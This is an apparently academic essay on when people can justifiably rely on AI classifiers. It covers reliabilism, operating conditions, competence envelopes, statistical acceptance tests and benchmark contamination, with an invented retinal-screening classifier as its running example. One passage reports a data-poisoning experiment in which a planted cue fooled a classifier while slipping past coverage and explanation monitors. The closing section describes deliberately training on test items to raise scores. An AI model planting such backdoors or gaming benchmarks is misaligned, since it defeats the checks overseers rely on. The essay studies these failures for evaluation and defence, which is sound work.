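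Durán illustrates this with a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random photograph from the "criminal" group higher than a random one from the other group, was 0.954. (Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time, which is not quite the same.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe its classifications, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's two categories had no connection to any established research on crime.

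Durán holds that justification doesn't require transparency, meaning an account of how the internal workings led to an output, because the indicators of reliability lie mostly outside the algorithm. He adds that justifying a network's outputs by pointing to the functions that computed them would be circular. That seems right if those functions are the only evidence. But inspecting a network can also reveal that it relies on something irrelevant, which is a good reason to distrust it. It is therefore more defensible to claim that people can be justified without transparency than to claim that transparency is useless to them.

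Durán admits that he has no rule for weighing indicators that conflict. His definition also leaves open what an "appropriate range" is, so it has the same problem as the case of the 34-year-old patient. His own example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, shows this. Watson did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

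### Institutions, users and stakes

Many of the indicators are only as good as the institutions behind them. Replication is little help if journals don't publish failures, and expert approval means little if the experts fear for their jobs. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, come close to raising this objection. Most users can't judge the indicators themselves, so they need certifiers, independent bodies that assess a system against recognised standards. Schmidt and Blatt think trust in certifiers is usually reasonable in liberal democracies, where free speech lets people expose misconduct. They also think certifiers need some transparency, namely a list of the main components, the design choices and the problems the developers expect.

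A defender of computational reliabilism can accept the dependence on institutions, since nearly all expert knowledge depends on them. Bad institutions deprive people of reasons to believe that a good classifier is reliable, but they don't make it unreliable. The director can recover some of those reasons by having specialists she trusts check a sample of the classifier's verdicts from her own clinics.

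Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism, in its original form, ascribed reliability to the computer alone, although people form the beliefs. They work with a project developing rescue robots, and describe a robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Similarly, the robot's radiation map works for solid sources, and a police officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

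Computational reliabilists have largely accepted this point. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the person and the AI system together as the process whose reliability matters. On this view, the clinics should measure how often the nurse's final decision is right. That rate may change when someone with less training replaces her, even though the classifier is locked.

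Schmidt and Blatt also complain that nobody has said how high the rate must be. They argue that it should rise with the moral stakes, and use an example from the philosophy of knowledge. You plan to pay in a cheque on Saturday because you remember that the bank is open then. If being late would cost you a small fine, we may say you know the bank will be open, but if it would be disastrous, we hesitate and think you should check the opening hours. Some philosophers reply that your evidence is the same in both cases, so you know in both or in neither, and the stakes affect only what you should do. The clinics don't have to settle that dispute, because both sides agree that the director should want a higher rate before relying on verdicts whose errors could blind someone.

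### Decisions that people can contest

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief in an unexplained output, but they deny that it can justify a morally serious decision. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that courts have used in decisions about releasing prisoners. It estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but the prisoner can't argue with the score or tell the program about new circumstances. Smart and colleagues say a decision is morally justified only if people can contest it and somebody is accountable for it. They propose a "wrapper" of human procedures around the program to provide both.

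A reliabilist can agree, because reliabilism is a theory about belief, not about the fairness of decisions. The procedures around the classifier may also make the process more reliable, since a successful challenge exposes an error. How well this works depends on whether the decision can be checked later. A patient who doubts the verdict "refer" will soon see a specialist, who can examine his eye. A prisoner kept in jail by a court can never show that he wouldn't have reoffended, so the procedures in his case have to rely on reasons instead of a later check.

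### Could the verdict easily have been wrong?

Vandenburgh has a different reason for asking for more than reliability. He argues that we should trust a classifier only if we are in a position to *know* that its verdicts are correct, and a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock, when it happens to be 8:14, has a true belief and a good reason for it but doesn't know the time. Similarly, a court can't know that the Blue Bus company caused a crash just because it runs 80% of the city's buses.

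He suspects that many classifiers resemble these examples. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, and the networks picked up differences between the collections, such as the space above the patients' shoulders. A network like that could be right very often without responding to the disease. The example is also a problem for Buijsman's suggestion about accidents. Training explains the network's success on such images, so on his suggestion the success isn't accidental, even though it depends on where the patients stood.

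According to Vandenburgh, the missing condition is safety. A belief is safe if it couldn't easily have been wrong, meaning that it is also true in nearby possible situations where the person forms the same belief. The clock reader's belief isn't safe, because he could easily have looked a minute later and been wrong. Researchers can test a classifier for safety by changing the irrelevant features and keeping the relevant ones, or the reverse. DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients and found that the classifier performed worse.

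Safety doesn't require a classifier to ignore irrelevant features. Vandenburgh imagines a program that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant *y*, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "1" if the result is above 0.5. When *x* is 0 the result is always 0, and when *x* is 1 it is either 1 or 1.3, so *y* can change the result but can never make the answer wrong.

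Which cases count as nearby depends on where the network is used. If a network mistakes SARS for Covid, its correct Covid diagnoses may be safe in a hospital that almost never sees SARS and unsafe in one that often does. The possibility of an attacker fooling the network matters only if such attacks are likely there.

Safety is a demanding standard for a screening programme. At the 34-year-old's clinic, three out of four "refer" verdicts for people her age are false alarms. Even a correct verdict could therefore easily have been wrong, so by this standard nobody knows that it is right. The clinic can still sensibly act on these verdicts, as it can on any others with low predictive value.

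### Neither instrument nor expert

People rely on thermometers and doctors without checking every reading or opinion. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that trust in classifiers is different from both of these kinds of trust. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that philosophers don't yet have the right account of why.

A mercury thermometer works by a physical law, and a computer simulation carries out a procedure that scientists derived from theory, so trust in either rests on more than past success. Trust in an expert rests partly on a presumption that experts are honest and follow good practice. Duede argues that scientists don't stand in the same relation to the workings of a deep network as they do to an instrument's mechanism or an expert's reasoning.

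He also denies that a good record is enough. Developers can train several networks that score equally well on the same test and then behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are common taken together, so a test will miss many kinds of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of retinal photograph, each making up one photograph in 10,000. Together they make up 10% of the total. A random test of 1,000 photographs will usually miss any particular rare kind, but it will include about 100 rare photographs, and errors on those will lower the score. The test therefore gives a fair estimate of average accuracy, rare cases included, as long as the mix of photographs stays the same. It gives almost no information about accuracy on any one rare kind. Duede's argument therefore doesn't undermine the director's estimate of average accuracy, but it is a serious worry for a patient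 with an unusual eye, or for a new clinic where one of those kinds is common.

### The best available method

Another proposal is to justify a method by showing that it is the best one available, rather than that it is reliable. Hans Reichenbach defended induction this way. He conceded that nobody can prove induction will work, but argued that if any method of prediction works in the long run, induction will. Gerhard Schurz has developed the idea using results from machine learning theory that are closely related to the guarantee that a method will do about as well as the best rule in its set.

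Suppose that three methods each give a probability that a retina is damaged, and that we score each one by the gap between that number and the truth (1 for damaged, 0 for healthy). A clinic can average the three and keep shifting weight towards those with the smaller gaps so far. With a suitable rule for the weights, its total gap over *n* patients will exceed that of the best single method by at most

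√(*n* × ln 3 ÷ 2)

For 10,000 patients this comes to about 74, or less than 0.01 per patient. The proof assumes nothing about where the patients come from, so the result holds even if the population changes halfway through.

The guarantee is only relative to the best of the three methods, so if that method is poor, the clinic's average may be nearly as poor. Ferrario and colleagues make a similar point about "complementarity", where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Even a very unskilled person and a very inaccurate system can achieve this, so Ferrario and colleagues count complementarity as one indicator of reliability among several. A clinic that has to decide somehow has a good reason to use the best available method, but that doesn't give the patient a reason to believe the verdict. The weighting also needs the correct label for each patient before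 it can adjust, and a clinic that sends only its "refer" patients to a specialist doesn't learn the correct labels for the rest.

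## Writing down the operating conditions

So far, the invented classifier's normal conditions are a clean lens, a sharp picture, the original camera and an adult patient with diabetes. A nurse using this list would need to know how sharp the picture must be and how to tell that the lens is clean. Before the director can rely on the claim, somebody has to turn the list into a document that a nurse can follow. Makers of measuring instruments have long written such documents.

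### Rated operating conditions

A shop scale weighs correctly only within the limits of load, temperature and supply voltage that its maker states. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, calls such limits rated operating conditions. They "must be fulfilled during measurement" for the instrument to perform as designed. They are generally intervals, one for the quantity being measured and one for each "influence quantity", meaning anything else that affects the reading.

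The words "perform as designed" only explain what the list is for, though they may sound like the circular conditions that philosophers object to. The list for a particular scale contains entries such as "−10 to 40 °C", and a shopkeeper can check the temperature without knowing what the flour weighs.

OIML's *rated operating conditions* (2022), an entry in a vocabulary of legal metrology, keeps a wording from 1993 under which an instrument's errors should stay below a specified maximum within the stated ranges. Developers of a classifier can copy this pairing, but a scale's limit applies to each reading, whereas a classifier's 95% is an average over many cases. In the earlier example of 8,000 photographs from the original camera, the classifier was right for 80% of patients under 40 and 96% of the others. A university clinic where half the patients are under 40 could meet every condition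 on the list and still get only 88%. Developers therefore have to state the expected mix of patients in the document or give a separate rate for each group.

JCGM's *reference operating condition* is a condition that applies when someone evaluates an instrument or compares results. Some engineers use the term for the conditions under which an instrument's uncertainty is smallest. If expert photographers took all the test photographs in a research hospital, the score was measured under conditions like these, and the director shouldn't assume that it also holds for photographs taken by a busy nurse. JCGM's *limiting operating condition* is an extreme that an instrument must survive without damage, so that it works properly afterwards. A dusty photograph doesn't damage a locked classifier, because the weights stay the same, but it might damage a classifier that keeps learning from its inputs.

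Measurement science has mostly dealt with quantities, but a classifier gives a category. A draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, keeps the term "rated operating conditions" and adds a chapter on "nominal properties", which have categories instead of amounts. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that its working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI, and that the relevance of uncertainty in AI classification was one of the main points to emerge.

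### Operational design domains

Engineers who build automated vehicles call the operating conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. ISO's standard 34503 (2023) defines an ODD as the specific conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to function, including static features such as road type and dynamic ones such as traffic. The standard applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of the scale in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), where the system does all the driving but only within limits. Level 5 systems have an unlimited ODD, so there are no excluded conditions to list. The standard doesn't cover basic procedures for testing the conditions or requirements for monitoring them, so a company can follow it and still have no way to tell when its vehicle has left the ODD.

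Drafters disagree about which conditions the ODD should cover. A Chinese comment on a draft UN definition, reproduced in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, would limit the ODD to the vehicle's surroundings and use another term for the full set of conditions. A classifier's document needs to cover the full set, because a software update can change the classifier's judgements even if the patients and cameras stay the same.

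Regulators are still writing rules for automated driving. In June 2026 a UN forum approved a regulation that requires automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months, according to a notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The working group behind it has also produced guidance that covers how to define an operational design domain (ODD), according to GlobalAutoRegs.

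EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, asks for evidence that an AI system works reliably "within its declared operational domain". Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed rules on the subject in November 2025 and planned a second set for 2026.

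Aviation engineers also separate the conditions for a whole system from those for its machine-learning component. In the method of *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), they start with the operational domain of the whole product and work out a separate operational design domain (ODD) for each layer beneath it. They understand this step less well for machine learning than for conventional systems. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also calls for an ODD for the machine-learning component. The clinics need conditions at both levels. The screening service might require a room dark enough for patients' pupils to widen, but the classifier receives only pixels, so its matching condition is a minimum brightness in the photograph.

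Operating conditions can be stated exactly. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assess a classifier that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned move, under one set of conditions: dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with software version 5.2. In their invented log, the car speeds up from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second between two decisions, so only the first meets the conditions.

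They also specify that each decision counts as one case, however many camera frames went into it. The retinal document needs a similar rule. Suppose the developers measured a false-alarm rate of 5% per eye, but the clinics refer a patient if either eye is flagged. If errors in the two eyes are independent, a healthy patient's chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

### A specimen

Here is a specification for the invented classifier. The claim is that the classifier's verdicts agree with a specialist's examination for at least 95% of patients under the conditions below. Each patient has one photograph taken of each eye and receives one verdict.

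| Subject | Condition | How the clinic checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Diabetes, aged 40 or over, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy; age mix close to that of the test patients | Patient records; monthly table of ages |
| Camera | Original model, with no replacement sensor or flash | Inspection at installation and after repairs |
| Image quality | Sharpness of at least 60 out of 100; no specks on a test photograph of a white card | A separate program scores every photograph; a nurse photographs the card each morning |
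| Preparation | Cropping and resizing by the supplied program, version 2 | The program adds its version number to each file |
| Categories | "Refer" means moderate retinopathy or worse in either eye, by the second edition of the grading guide | Specialists confirm which edition they use |
| Model | Version 3.2, locked, with its original threshold | Software log |
| Prompt | None, because the classifier accepts only images | Not needed |
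| Period | Twelve months from the first day of use | Calendar |
| Use | Every "refer" leads to a specialist's appointment and every "do not refer" to new photographs within a year | Monthly check of bookings |

The entries for image processing and categories are easy to forget. Another program crops and shrinks each photograph before the classifier receives it. A new version of that program might shrink pictures by a different method and blur the smallest haemorrhages, even if the camera and classifier haven't changed. Similarly, if specialists lower the threshold for "refer" from moderate to mild retinopathy, the classifier's judgements stay the same but many of them become wrong.

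If the clinics used a language model that can read images, the document would need to quote the whole prompt, the written instruction that accompanies the image. "Is this retina damaged?" and "Should this patient see a specialist?" could produce different answers to the same photograph. The document should also record any setting that makes the model's answers vary from one run to the next, and the dated version of the model, since a supplier may update a model without changing its name.

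The last entry covers what people do with the verdicts, since a rate high enough for booking appointments may be too low for starting treatment. People's habits can also change the photographs. For example, nurses who come to trust the classifier may stop retaking slightly dark ones.

### Tests for a usable condition

The list is only useful if each condition on it passes four tests.

Someone must be able to check an operating condition without knowing whether the classifier's judgement was right. An age limit meets this requirement because a receptionist can read a patient's age from the record before anyone takes a photograph.

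An operating condition must also exclude some cases that occur in practice. "The photograph shows an eye" excludes almost nothing, so adding it to the list makes the claim of reliability no easier to support. A condition specifying the camera model excludes no photographs while every clinic uses the original model, but it will exclude some once a clinic starts using a different one.

The developers must state the condition before they see the test results. The specimen's age limit breaks this rule if they chose it after noticing that only 80% of verdicts on younger patients were right. They would then need new photographs to test it, as with the eyelashes.

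Finally, the people who use the classifier must be able to measure each operating condition. Cataract clouds the eye's lens and blurs the photograph, so "no early cataract" may be a sensible restriction, but a clinic can apply it only if it has an instrument for detecting early cataract.

"Images of adequate quality" is a common condition, but it can fail badly if quality is judged by whether the classifier was right. Suppose the clinics test 1,000 photographs, of which 900 are sharp and 100 blurred. The classifier is right about 855 of the sharp ones and 60 of the blurred ones, or 91.5% overall. If "adequate" means that the classifier could read the photograph correctly, the 85 errors are excluded and it scores 915 out of 915. A specialist who judges image quality with the classifier's verdict and her own diagnosis in front of her may unintentionally apply this definition, calling a picture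 poor because the classifier got it wrong.

The developers can repair the condition by defining "adequate" as a sharpness score of at least 60 from a separate program, and fixing that threshold on the tuning set. If exactly the 900 sharp photographs score 60 or more, the classifier is right on 855 of them, or 95%. The repaired condition excludes 60 photographs that the classifier got right and keeps 45 that it got wrong, which a boundary drawn around the errors would not do.

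### Narrow and wide conditions

Narrow conditions are easier to support. The developers need test photographs from only one camera and a limited group of patients, and a good average is less likely to hide a group with poor results. But narrow conditions also exclude many people. If six conditions each independently rule out 5% of patients, just over a quarter will fail at least one.

Patients who fail the conditions still need someone to look at their eyes. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 10% of them with the disease, the classifier sent 1,400 to a specialist. If about 2,650 patients fail the conditions and go straight to a specialist, and the classifier refers 14% of the rest, the total rises to about 3,700. A developer who narrows the conditions to raise the success rate may therefore send specialists many more patients. A strict limit on image sharpness will also tend to exclude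 patients who especially need screening, because cataract blurs the images and is more common in older people and people with diabetes.

Wide conditions avoid this but need much more evidence. A claim that covers a second camera needs photographs from that camera of both older and younger patients, because the classifier may work when only the camera or the age group changes but fail when both do. The developers can publish a separate rate for each range of cases instead of choosing a single width.

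### The competence envelope

A list records each condition as either met or not met. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose measuring how far a system has moved from its calibration conditions along four coordinates of "stress". Drift is how easily a second classifier can tell new inputs from the original ones, and scarcity is a shortage of data, measured mostly by the number of training examples. Contamination is corrupted or tampered data, and resource degradation is a loss of computing power, memory or sensor bandwidth. The competence envelope is the region of this four-dimensional space where two measures both stay within chosen limits.

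One measure is coverage. For each input, the system gives a set of categories instead of a single verdict, and its designers calibrate the sets so that about 90% of them contain the correct category. Shakhovska and colleagues accept coverage of 88% or more. The other measure concerns explanations. It compares how heavily the model relies on each feature of its input, a pattern they call φ, with a reference pattern φ₀:

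S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

If the patterns match exactly, S is 0, and they accept values up to 0.20.

Their existence theorem states that every model has a competence envelope, which includes the starting point and some space around it. At the starting point, coverage reaches its target because the designers calibrated the sets there, and S is 0 because the reference pattern is the model's own. If both measures change continuously, they remain acceptable nearby. The proof is correct, but it doesn't require the model to be any good. A classifier whose scores had nothing to do with the eye could reach 90% coverage by usually answering "refer or do not refer", and it would still have an envelope. The theorem also doesn't give the envelope's size.

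The experiments give it some content. In the main one, Shakhovska and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on January's messages from eleven war-reporting channels on Telegram. It had to predict which messages readers would forward most. These are its results in later months with 2,400 training examples:

| Month in 2026 | Measured drift | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.20 | 93.3% | 83.5% |
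| February | 0.40 | 89.0% | 75.2% |
| March | 0.75 | 87.2% | 71.7% |
| April | 0.65 | 83.9% | 68.2% |
| May | 0.57 | 81.5% | 65.2% |

The decline in coverage is well supported, because coverage fell every month and also fell over time for four other types of model and on Reddit posts about climate. The drift coordinate is less convincing, because it peaked in March and then fell while the classifier kept getting worse. A rule that accepted drift up to 0.60 would have excluded March and April but included May, the worst month. February lies inside the envelope even though accuracy had already dropped by eight points.

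Coverage can also favour the worse of two classifiers. In March, a model trained on 300 examples met the coverage limit, while one trained on 4,000 missed it despite its higher accuracy (72.7% against 68.3%). The first model presumably passed by giving both categories more often. The limit on S would have rejected it, which supports using two measures. Shakhovska and colleagues add that drift barely changes the explanation measure, S, but their design more or less guarantees this because they calculated S from the model's weights, which were the same in every month.

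They had also hoped to find a law that would let developers predict the effect of a new combination of stresses without testing it. When scarcity was combined with corrupted labels, the harm was close to the sum of the separate harms in all three data sets, so they found no general law that stresses make each other worse. But the harms from drift and scarcity don't simply add up. Cutting the training set from 4,000 examples to 300 lowered accuracy by 14 points in January and only 5 in May.

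The paper's main theorem concerns two models that behave identically on every case in the test population but differ when some new feature appears. No measure of accuracy or coverage on that population can distinguish them. In a constructed example, both scored 82%, and one fell to 41% once the feature appeared. The retinal classifier had the same problem with its camera-dependent category. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that finding the difference requires access to a model's internal workings. That follows only if developers never test outside the original population, since they could also find the difference by running both models on photographs from a second camera.

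Reading the internal workings didn't reliably expose such a feature either. In one experiment, the researchers planted a rare cue in the training messages to make the classifier treat it as a sign of popularity. At full strength, the cue fooled the classifier on about 88% of unpopular messages, while coverage stayed at 90%. S rose steadily from 0.10 to 0.18 in response to the attack but remained below the limit of 0.20, so the combined certificate would have passed the corrupted classifier. In a similar test on a language model, the explanation check missed the planted phrase. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that this was because they ran the check on messages that didn't contain the phrase.

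They also claim that a monitor that needs no labels can anticipate errors "up to six years ahead". The evidence is five yearly readings from Reddit, for 2019 to 2023, each taken from that year's posts. It shows that the monitor's readings rose along with the error rate, not that they forecast errors years in advance.

None of the experiments used retinal photographs, and the coordinates couldn't replace the specimen's list. A high drift score would alert a nurse to a change without showing whether the camera or the patients had caused it. The number of training examples doesn't change after the developers lock the model. The definition of "refer" and the way nurses use the verdicts have no coordinate.

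A smaller case in the paper is closer to what a clinic needs. Satellite radar suggested that ten of 17 bridges near Kyiv had war damage. Shakhovska and colleagues accepted this result only for the eight bridges where the radar data from before the fighting were reliable enough, and sent the other two for inspection. This condition isn't circular, because an engineer can grade the earlier data without knowing whether a bridge is damaged. The paper doesn't report what inspectors found at the two bridges, so we don't know whether the excluded results were wrong.

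## Testing within the stated conditions

According to the specimen specification, the classifier's verdicts agree with a specialist's examination for at least 95% of the patients who meet the stated conditions. The developers can test this claim on a few thousand new patients. They should decide how many errors to tolerate before they start, because people who have spent years building a classifier can talk themselves into accepting almost any result.

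### A limit for each kind of error

A missed case and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Suppose the director judges that missing one diseased patient is as bad as 30 unnecessary specialist appointments. (She would put it higher if "do not refer" patients didn't have new photographs within a year.) For 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them with the disease, she can add up the harm in units of one unnecessary appointment:

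harm = (30 × 1,000 × miss rate) + (9,000 × false-alarm rate)

If both rates are 5%, the harm is 1,500 + 450 = 1,950. A miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 15% give 600 + 1,350, which is also 1,950. She can use the harm from each kind of error to decide how to trade one against the other, but this doesn't determine a single pair of limits. She also needs to know how many unnecessary appointments the specialists can handle to choose a pair.

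A classifier that misses 2% of diseased patients and flags 15% of healthy ones would be wrong about 13.7% of patients and so would not meet the 95% claim, yet the director judges it no more harmful than one with rates of 5% and 5%. The overall error rate is therefore a poor basis for acceptance when one kind of error does more harm than the other. The specialists can't handle 1,350 unnecessary appointments, so the director decides that the classifier may miss at most 5% of diseased patients and flag at most 5% of healthy ones. A classifier that meets both limits also meets the 95% claim.

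### A random sample that the developers haven't seen

The developers need a random sample of patients who meet the conditions. They could list everyone who attends the original hospitals over several months, remove those who fail a condition, and use a computer to pick 3,000 of the rest at random. One patient in ten has the disease, so the sample would include about 300 patients with it and 2,700 without it.

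Diseased patients on a specialist's waiting list would be cheaper to find, but their disease tends to be more advanced and easier to detect, so the classifier would probably miss fewer cases than in ordinary screening. The developers should also report how many patients they removed and why. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which describes the trial that led the FDA to clear IDx-DR, reports usable images for 96.1% of participants.

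Someone outside the development team should hold the test photographs and labels until the developers have locked the model and its threshold. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes the test as a game in which a learner tries to convince a sceptical verifier. The learner must commit to a classifier before the verifier draws the test examples.

### From a count of errors to a bound

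Suppose the classifier misses 6 of the 300 diseased patients (2%) and flags 100 of the 2,700 healthy ones (3.7%). Both rates are under 5%, but the sample may have been lucky, so the developers need to know how high the true rates could be.

If a classifier's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability that it makes *k* errors or fewer in *n* cases is

P(at most *k* errors) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

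where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* cases are the errors. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* for which this probability is still at least 5%. Any higher error rate would have produced so few errors less than one time in twenty. For 6 misses in 300 the bound is about 3.9%, and for 100 false alarms in 2,700 it is about 4.4%. Both are below 5%, so the classifier passes.

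When there are no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the *p* that makes this equal to 0.05. This bound is very nearly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations without a complication. For example, 60 operations without a complication show only that the complication rate is probably below 5%.

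These are the numbers of cases needed for the bound to fall below a given limit:

| Errors found | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |

A limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many test cases. Langford warns against the common shortcut of taking the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. When a classifier makes no errors, the standard deviation is zero, so the shortcut implies that its true error rate is exactly zero, even if it was tested on only ten cases.

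The 95% means that if the true miss rate is above 5%, a test like this one will wrongly pass the classifier at most 5% of the time. The chance that this classifier is good enough also depends on how likely that was before the test, so a pass doesn't make it 95%.

The rule also fails some classifiers that are good enough. With 300 diseased patients, a classifier passes the test for misses if it misses no more than 8. One with a true miss rate of 2% passes about 85% of the time, but one with a true rate of 4%, which also meets the director's limit, passes only 15% of the time. Developers who expect to be close to the limit need a larger sample.

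Developers can't keep adding patients until the classifier passes. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 1%, tested against a limit of 1%, has a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. If the developers respond to a first error by extending the test to 473 cases, and to a second by extending it to 628, its chance of passing at some stage rises to about 9%, even though each stage would be a valid 95% test on its own. Extensions are legitimate if the developers plan them in advance and use a stricter standard at each stage.

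The IDx-DR trial had preset limits of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the device had to exceed both. Its observed specificity was 90.7% (95% confidence interval 88.3% to 92.7%), so even the lower bound was well above the limit. Its observed sensitivity was 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%), which counted as a success in the trial although the lower bound was below the limit. The device would have failed on sensitivity under the director's rule, which requires the lower bound to exceed the limit too. The trial had only 198 participants with the disease, and would have needed more than 600 to meet that rule at the same observed sensitivity.

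### When every slice must pass

A classifier can do well on average but badly in one slice of patients, so the director may want separate evidence for each slice. Five age bands and two types of diabetes make ten slices. To test each as thoroughly as the whole, the developers need 300 diseased patients in every slice, which raises the total from 3,000 patients to 30,000. Even the minimum test, 59 diseased patients with no misses, takes about 590 patients per slice. If a slice contains only 2% of patients, the developers would have to examine about 29,500 patients at random to find 590 in that slice. They would do better to sample each slice separately, then weight the results by the size of each slice to recover the overall rate.

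The drug safety paper *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to age and sex groups in the same way. If none of 3,000 people who take a drug has a certain reaction, the upper limit on the rate of that reaction is 0.1%. If 150 of those people are over 80, the limit for that age group is 2%.

If the director accepts the classifier only when it passes in all ten slices, she doesn't need a stricter standard for each slice. A classifier that is bad in one slice would still have to pass there to be accepted, which happens at most 5% of the time. But requiring ten passes also makes good classifiers more likely to be rejected. One with an 85% chance of passing in each slice has only about a 20% chance of passing in all ten.

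She needs more cases per slice if she uses the classifier in whichever slices pass. If the classifier is bad in all ten slices, the probability that at least one passes can reach 40%. The simplest remedy, which Langford's proofs also use, is to divide the permitted 5% equally among the slices, so that each has a 0.5% chance of a wrong pass. For an error limit of 1% and no observed errors, this raises the requirement from 299 cases per slice to 528.

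Developers sometimes offer the weaker evidence that they found no significant difference between groups. A later retinal trial, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, reports this for sex, race and ethnicity. This is reassuring when the groups are large. But if a classifier caught 90% of diseased patients in one group and 80% in another, a test with 100 diseased patients from each group would find a significant difference only about half the time.

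### Choosing on the test set

The binomial bound applies to one classifier, fixed before the test. Suppose the developers test twenty versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, on samples of 299 cases. Each version has a 5% chance of making no errors. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one version makes no errors would be 64%. Versions tested on the same photographs tend to make some of the same errors, which lowers this chance, but usually not to 5%.

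The same thing happens when developers choose the threshold on the test set. The retinal classifier gives each photograph a score and labels it "refer" if the score is high enough. If the developers try twenty thresholds on the test photographs and keep the one with the fewest errors, they have in effect tested twenty classifiers and reported only the best result, which is partly due to luck.

Langford's method shows how many more cases this requires. If the developers list the twenty versions in advance and divide the 5% among them, the winner needs 597 cases without an error instead of 299, however much the versions' errors overlap. Doubling the number of cases is a modest increase for twenty attempts, provided the developers disclose them all.

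The correction for testing several versions on the same test set is much harder to calculate when developers look at the errors, adjust the model and test it again. The second version then depends on the first result, so the correction would have to cover every version they might have built in response to any result. It is usually simpler to choose the version and threshold on the tuning set and keep the test set for one final use.

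### Test items in the training data

A test set can also lose its value if some of its cases were in the training data. This can happen by accident with retinal photographs, when a test patient's photographs from a year earlier were put in the training set. The classifier has then already been trained on the pattern of blood vessels in her eyes. Suppose this is true of a quarter of the test patients, and the classifier is right about all of them. If its error rate on new patients is 5.6%, the measured rate will be about 4.2%, and with 3,000 patients the bound will be about 4.9%. Testing more patients with the same overlap moves the bound closer to 4.2%, and so further below the true rate.

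Language models have this problem on a large scale, because developers train them on text from all over the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get into the training data, including copied files, blog posts that discuss the answers, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Developers often remove exact copies but can miss paraphrases. These tests mostly cover mathematics, programming or general knowledge, but any bound on error rates drawn from them also assumes that the items are new.

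Controlled experiments show how much contamination can raise test scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a model, one trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six public tests. The second copy scored 10.8 percentage points higher on average across those tests. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that including even one copy of a mathematics test in the training data lowered models' error rate below the level projected for unlimited computing power. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect. These models had at most 344 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

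*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) contains the most direct evidence from models already in circulation. Researchers gave four openly available models a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then produced other questions from the same test with their answers and, in one case, a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

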